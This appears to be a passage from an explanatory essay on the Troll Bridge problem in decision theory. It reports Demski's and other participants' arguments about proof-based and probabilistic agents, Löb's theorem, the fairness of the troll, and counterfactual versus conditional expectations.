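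The argument is less settled for logical inductors, the market-based reasoners described earlier. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent is exploring. The payoff is 1 for crossing safely, 0 for an explosion, and 0.5 for staying. Demski expects the agent to cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then find the proof and stop. *Troll Bridge* leaves out the derivation. *passing troll bridge* calls Demski's argument "rather sketchy" and reports that further discussion had shown such an agent might be able to cross after all.

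Whether the agent crosses can depend on how quickly prices respond to proofs. If L has been proved but still costs less than a dollar, traders can buy it for a sure profit, which pushes its price to a dollar. If the price gets there before the agent decides, the agent stays. If something delays the rise, the agent can still expect a good result just after the proof appears, cross for that reason and arrive safely. L would then be false for that crossing, and the argument that L is true if it is provable would fail.

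Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he describes this as reasoning logically "with some looseness". He finds the remedy interesting but unprincipled. Responding to proofs faster normally counts as an improvement, because the reasoner stops leaving guaranteed profits to others, but here it would make the agent stop crossing.

Another participant proposed that the agent should recognise this line of thought as dangerous and stop before reaching the proof. Demski objected that the proof is short, so an agent that stops early enough to miss it has also had little time to form sensible beliefs about anything else. Returning to an earlier state of mind after finding the proof can also fail. Suppose a predictor does nothing unless the agent realises that the predictor rewards one action and punishes the rest. An agent that realises this and then erases the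 thought no longer knows which action to take, but the predictor still punishes it.

### The case for refusing

Several readers thought the agent was right. One reasoned that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and had therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up and the agent should not cross. Another pointed out that anyone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent. On this view, the agent knows what kind of agent it is. It wants certainty about its own logic, and it isn't to blame for being unable to get it.

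Demski finds it odd that the agent reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. A participant defended this reasoning, arguing that PA would be inconsistent if a rolling ball both stopped and kept rolling. In a sense, then, PA's consistency depends on the ball, and an agent that can't rule out that PA is inconsistent can't rule out such a ball. Demski answered that the agent can rule out such a ball. For any given statement, PA proves that it is not both true and false, so an agent that reasons in PA is certain that the ball won't do both. The agent can't prove that no number codes a proof of a contradiction, but that is a different claim.

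Demski came to think that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, given that it never takes risks. This defence is much harder to extend to the probabilistic agent. Anyone who approves of its refusal has to accept that it gives up 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001, which it had no reason to expect before it found the proof. They also have to accept the agent's choice of 5 over 10 in Eisenstat's world.

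They also take on an old problem for evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. At the bridge, inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, because it makes the agent cross and makes the troll blow up the bridge. The evidential agent and the agent at the bridge both evaluate an act by adding the assumption that they do it to what they know and seeing what follows. Demski has defended evidential decision theory against many such examples, but he says his defences don't work here.

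### Whether the troll is fair

Supporters of proof-based decision theory have also argued that the troll merely punishes their way of reasoning. This complaint is stronger against the probabilistic version, where the troll looks at which rule made the agent cross, so two agents that both cross can get different payoffs. In the original version, the troll looks only at the action and whether PA is consistent. Someone who rejects that version as unfair needs a stricter standard of fairness than the usual one, and has to explain why Eisenstat's world, which has no troll, also violates that standard.

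A one-boxer who makes this complaint also has to answer two-boxers, who say the same about Newcomb's predictor.

Demski accepts that some trolls are unfair. Suppose an agent learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning. A troll that punishes exploration can keep this agent off the bridge if it initially expects crossing to go badly, but not if it expects crossing to go well, in which case it crosses every time. If the troll also punishes anyone who crosses without a record of successful crossings, no agent can build up that record, so none gets across. Demski sees nothing wrong with an agent that stays away from that bridge. For him, a real Troll Bridge must make the agent refuse to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, while leaving the impression that it could have crossed safely.

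One reader doubted that any definition of a dumb reason could defeat evidential agents without defeating all other agents too. Suppose an agent crosses for a dumb reason whenever it crosses despite a proof that crossing yields −10. Then if L is provable, any agent that crosses does so for a dumb reason and gets −10, whatever decision theory it follows. So L again follows from its own provability, and the bridge is unsafe for every kind of agent. Demski replied that this definition assumes that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions. He would rather tailor the troll to each theory, using a reason that the theory's own supporters would call bad. For an agent that relies on proofs, an inconsistent logic is such a reason.

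### If the conditional is the wrong counterfactual

Demski thinks the agent's conditional does not show what would happen if the agent crossed. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, that a poor player would bungle the next few moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail.

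A reader replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day may sensibly treat a foolish-looking move as a warning about the moves to come. Demski conceded this but still objected to the circular case, where the move looks foolish only because the player expects to follow it with mistakes, and the player expects mistakes only because the move looks foolish. He thinks the probabilistic agent at the bridge is in that position. Another commenter argued that the conditional is right for someone watching the agent, but that the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause.

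Every version of the problem relies on the diagonal step or something like it, but dropping that step is an unattractive solution. Without it, the agent is exposed to the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls.

Another approach gives the agent separate beliefs about what each action would lead to, and requires only that the belief about the action it actually takes be correct. The agent can then value crossing at 10 even if it has proved L, so the Löbian argument fails at the step from "L is provable" to "the agent did not expect more from crossing". Eisenstat favoured a theory of this kind for some time.

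The drawback is that such beliefs can stay wrong forever about actions the agent doesn't take. Demski's example is a Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one if the predictor expects one-boxing. An agent that treats the contents as fixed may one-box as an experiment and get $10. It concludes that two-boxing would have paid $11, and since it did not two-box, nothing contradicts this. The agent seems unable to come around to the rival view, that two-boxing pays $1. Demski also argues that whenever an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a series of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss, and Eisenstat came to agree.

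Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in every real situation but not by definition. Suppose the agent has learned from experience that crossing yields 10. In the imagined case where L is provable, its conditional expectation drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10. It crosses because it expects a good result, which the troll accepts, and it gets 10. So L does not follow from its own provability, and Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove it. In reality there is no proof of L, so both expectations can be 10, and the bets that would exploit a difference between them never become available.

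Such an agent must be willing to act against a proof about the consequences of its action. A reader worried that it would then also ignore conclusive evidence in other situations. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice" he was making, and added that the agent would never see such a proof at the bridge. He had not yet constructed a theory in which the two expectations agree when it matters, and he left open which rules would achieve this without making L provable again.
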